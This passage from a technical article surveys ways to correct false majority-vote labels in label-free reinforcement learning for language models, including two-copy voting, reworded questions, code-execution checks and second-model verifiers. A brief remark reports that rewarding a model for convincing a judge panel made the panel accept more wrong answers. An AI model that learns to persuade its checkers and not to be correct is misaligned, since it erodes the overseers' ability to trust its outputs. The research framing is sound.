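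This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of error. When a majority label is wrong, at least as many rollouts match it as give the right answer, so there are more false "correct" marks to fix. Tan and colleagues also ran a fairer test that kept the total error constant and changed only its direction, and rewards that were too high still did more harm than rewards that were too low.

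In the table, correcting a tenth of the false marks added nine points, so an audit might also serve as a repair. The repair would normally take far more ground truth than an audit needs, because finding a random tenth of the false marks means getting it for about a tenth of the training questions.

Their own repair, RLER, needs no ground truth. It works as follows:

1. Two copies of the model each produce eight rollouts, and all 16 vote together.
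2. Each rollout earns a mixture of its answer's vote share and the usual reward of 1 or 0 for matching the majority.
3. The method drops some rollouts before training, including many that match an uncertain majority.
4. Each copy trains on a different part of the questions, so that the two develop differently.
5. At the end, the method merges the copies into one model.

The reward in step 2 is

r = (1 − α) · s + α · h,

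where s is the vote share, h is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the others, and α is the confidence in the majority. For simplicity, let α be the majority's vote share. With 30% for the wrong answer 12 and 20% for the right answer 15, their rewards are 0.51 and 0.14, instead of 1 and 0. If the wrong answer has 90% and the right one 10%, the rewards are 0.99 and 0.01, almost the same as in ordinary voting.

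On six sets of competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.5% with RLER, 33.0% with majority labels and 38.9% with true answers. The gap to true answers was much wider on the arithmetic problems, where the smaller Qwen model reached 71.5% with four copies, 57.4% with majority labels and 93.2% with true answers. With four copies, the share of problems that it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% before training to 75.8% afterwards.

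Tan and colleagues also trained the small model on random rewards, and it did not improve. They had generated the arithmetic problems themselves, so the model could not have memorised them from a public test. The gains from majority labels and RLER on these problems therefore came from information in the labels.

All the copies in RLER start from the same weights, so they begin with the same consistent errors. Their joint vote was at most five points more accurate than the average copy, and this advantage shrank to two points by the end of training. RLER mainly reduces sampling noise and errors that only one copy develops. With two copies, it also takes about twice as much memory.

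### Asking in another form

A consistent error may depend on the wording of the question. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, have the model rewrite each question and then answer both versions. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares,

2 · p₀ · p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₀ is its share on the original question and p₁ its share on the new version.

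Suppose a wrong answer gets 60% of the votes on the original question and 10% on the rewritten one, while the right answer gets 30% and 35%. Adding the shares puts the wrong answer ahead, 70 to 65, but taking their harmonic mean puts the right answer ahead, 0.32 to 0.17, because a low share on either version greatly lowers the harmonic mean.

The method assumes that right answers keep about the same share of the votes when a question is reworded and that wrong answers do not. Wang and colleagues found that the models they examined repeated right answers across wordings more often than wrong ones. But a wrong answer that comes from a misconception about the subject can get 60% of the votes on both versions and still win. The model may also change a question's meaning while rewriting it, and the right answer to the original may then lose votes.

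Across five models and six test sets, the method matched or beat every other label-free method in 28 of 30 cases. Wang and colleagues gave all the methods the same number of rollouts. Training with their method remained stable, whereas several of the others peaked and then declined. Much of the advantage seems to come from parts of the method other than how it chooses labels. When the researchers kept the rewritten questions but chose labels by majority vote, accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 78.5% to 77.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 79.8% to 79.0% for Qwen3-8B.

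Another option is to choose the label by comparing solutions instead of counting votes. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues group the rollouts by final answer and take one solution from each group. The model summarises these solutions, compares them and selects the most plausible one as the label, so an answer from one rollout can beat an answer from 20.

This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, which is 9.1 points higher than with majority training, or nearly three of the 30 problems. The comparison can correct a consistent error only if at least one rollout contains the right answer and the model selects it. When all the rollouts give the same wrong answer, the model has no alternative to compare it with. Having the judge answer the problem itself first could add one, if its answer differs from theirs.

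### Evidence from outside the model

Running a program can catch a calculation error even when the model repeats it many times. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds this check to majority voting. For each rollout, a verifier model turns the reasoning into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one.

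Suppose 30 of 64 rollouts give the same wrong answer and two of them pass the check, while 15 give the right answer and eight of them pass. If each passing rollout counts as five votes, the wrong answer gets 28 + 2 · 5 = 38 votes and the right one gets 7 + 8 · 5 = 47, so the label changes from the wrong answer to the right one.

The method beat majority training in all 15 combinations of model and test set. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved most on AIME 2024, where it reached 20.8% accuracy, compared with 15.8% under majority training. When the verifier did not run the programs, accuracy reached only 18.3%. With 16 rollouts, the full method reached 20.0% and used 60% fewer tokens than majority training with 64 rollouts.

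The model being trained can also write the programs itself, so that only their execution happens outside the model. This worked almost as well as a separate verifier for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, but it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by less than one point.

Fewer than 40% of the rollouts that passed the check had the right answer, although the verifier's verdicts were correct for 73% to 75% of the rollouts. The interpreter runs the program correctly, but the program comes from the rollout's own reasoning. If that reasoning is based on a misreading of the question, the program may repeat the error and confirm a wrong answer.

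This explains why extra votes worked better than discarding every rollout that failed. A very weak verifier with 0.5 billion parameters made the labels less stable than those from ordinary voting. Letting the model run code while it answered, with no separate check, also lowered accuracy.

The check is much stronger when the program represents the question itself. Liao and colleagues tested this on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The verifier translated the characters' statements into logical constraints, and a solver checked whether an answer satisfied them. Training with this verifier raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, while training on majority answers lowered it to 48.6%.

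When items are sorted into two classes, a few human labels can provide the outside evidence. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) starts with a language model's labels, which split the items into a "positive" and a "negative" pile, and uses 50 correctly labelled examples to estimate the share of truly positive items in each pile.

Call these shares θ₁ and θ₂. Let A be a classifier's average loss on the first pile when the target is "positive", and B the same average on the second pile. If the false labels within each class are random, the average loss on truly positive items is

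[(1 − θ₂) · A − (1 − θ₁) · B] / (θ₁ − θ₂).

With θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = 0.3, this is 1.4A − 0.4B. The subtraction cancels the part of A that comes from negative items in the positive pile. A similar formula gives the loss on truly negative items. Asano and colleagues train a smaller classifier on the corrected losses, use it to relabel all the items, and repeat this five times.

They tested the method on fake news, Romanian satire, unsafe replies, posts about COVID-19, patents and proteins. On the first three, using 50 examples worked about as well as knowing the exact shares. On the COVID-19 posts and proteins, using 50 examples gave a worse start, but the difference shrank over the rounds. On the patents and proteins, GPT-4o's accuracy fell when it revised its own labels, while the corrected classifier improved.

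Fifty examples give only rough estimates. If 20 of 25 items from one pile are positive, the 95% interval for the pile's share of positives runs from 61% to 91%. The formula also becomes unstable when θ₁ and θ₂ are close, because it divides by their difference. In one test on fake news, where the first labels were about 60% accurate, the method helped little.

A more basic limit is the assumption that false labels are random within each class. If a model mislabels every patent on one kind of plastic, the 50 examples may be enough to tell how many labels are false, but not which ones. The classifier can still correct some of these errors if the patents resemble correctly labeled ones, but the formula does not guarantee this.

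### A second model

A second model can reject an answer that the first one gives every time. The measure that Gorbett and Jana propose does not require the second model to write anything. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and the score is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log q_t),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and q_t is the probability that the second model gives to the t-th token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 1.18. With 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10, which suggests an error.

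On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own entropy. Some of the best results came from models of the same size. When Qwen2.5-7B read OLMo-7B's answers, the AUROC was 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing, at 0.503. Qwen was the more accurate model, though, with 72% of the questions correct compared with OLMo's 56%.

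If the second model is allowed to write its own answer, simply comparing the two answers works better. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs of models that differ in accuracy by more than five points.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's verdict, P(True) | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Second model's score for the wording | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
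| Whether the two answers match | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| First model's semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

The difference is largest on GSM8K, where the wording score has to cover a long chain of reasoning. The wording score can also penalise a right answer that the second model would have phrased differently. Comparing answers takes more compute, however, because the second model must solve every problem.

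These signals cannot detect an error that both models make. When Qwen2.5-7B scored Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions supplied with passages, the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in knowledge. Every second model in the study was at least as accurate as the first, so it is unclear how well a weaker one would do.

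In *Too Consistent to Detect*, a Llama model rarely repeated a Qwen model's consistent errors, but Zhou's panel of three different models accepted most of the wrong answers that training had made more convincing. Models with different factual gaps may therefore still accept wrong answers because of the same persuasive features.

In the hundred-question example, the model had 55 stable right answers and 18 repeated errors. Suppose a second model agrees with 50 of the right answers, and the developer keeps only the labels that both models agree on. If the second model shares two of the 18 errors, precision is 50/52, or 96%. If it shares nine, precision is 50/59, or 85%. The developer can find out which figure is closer to the truth by auditing the answers that the models agree on.

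A second model is safer as a filter than as a reward, because rewarding a model for convincing Zhou's panel made the panel accept more wrong answers.

### Comparing the steps

The results in this table come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In rows with two percentages, the first is for ordinary majority labels. The row on reworded questions is an exception, because both versions in it use the reworded questions.

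| Step | Sampling noise | Consistent error | Example result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of confident labels | Measures it | Measures it | 14 false in 200: about 4% to 11% | Errors on rare topics |
| Abstention and negative labels | Reduces it | Removes some weak majorities | AIME 2025: 16.8% → 26.9% | Wrong answers with many votes |
| Vote-share weights | Reduces it | Weakens small majorities | Six test sets: 42.2% → 51.0% | Wrong answers with many votes |
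| Two copies voting (RLER) | Reduces it | Reduces errors of one copy | Six test sets: 33.0% → 37.5% | Errors in the starting model |
| Reworded questions | Reduces it | Reduces errors tied to wording | MATH-500: 79.0% → 79.8% | Misconceptions |
| Comparing candidate answers | Can correct it | Corrects some if a right candidate exists | AIME 2024: 46.7% → 55.8% | Unanimous errors |
| Code execution in voting | Can correct it | Reduces calculation errors | AIME 2024: 15.8% → 20.8% | Misread questions |
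| 50 labelled examples | Corrects for its average rate | Corrects for its average rate | Close to using exact shares on three tasks | Errors concentrated in one kind of item |
| Second model | Can flag it | Flags errors the models do not share | MMLU: AUROC 0.727, against 0.595 for own entropy | Shared errors |

The audit can guide the choice. If most of the false labels change when the model answers again, abstention or weighting may be enough. If the model repeats the same wrong answers, the developer needs outside evidence or a second model.

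For example, suppose the 10,000 labels include 300 false ones from sampling noise and 400 from errors the model makes consistently, which have large majorities. Withholding the 3,000 labels with the smallest majorities might remove all 300 errors from noise. The other 400 would remain among 7,000 labels, so the share of false labels would fall only from 7% to 5.7%.
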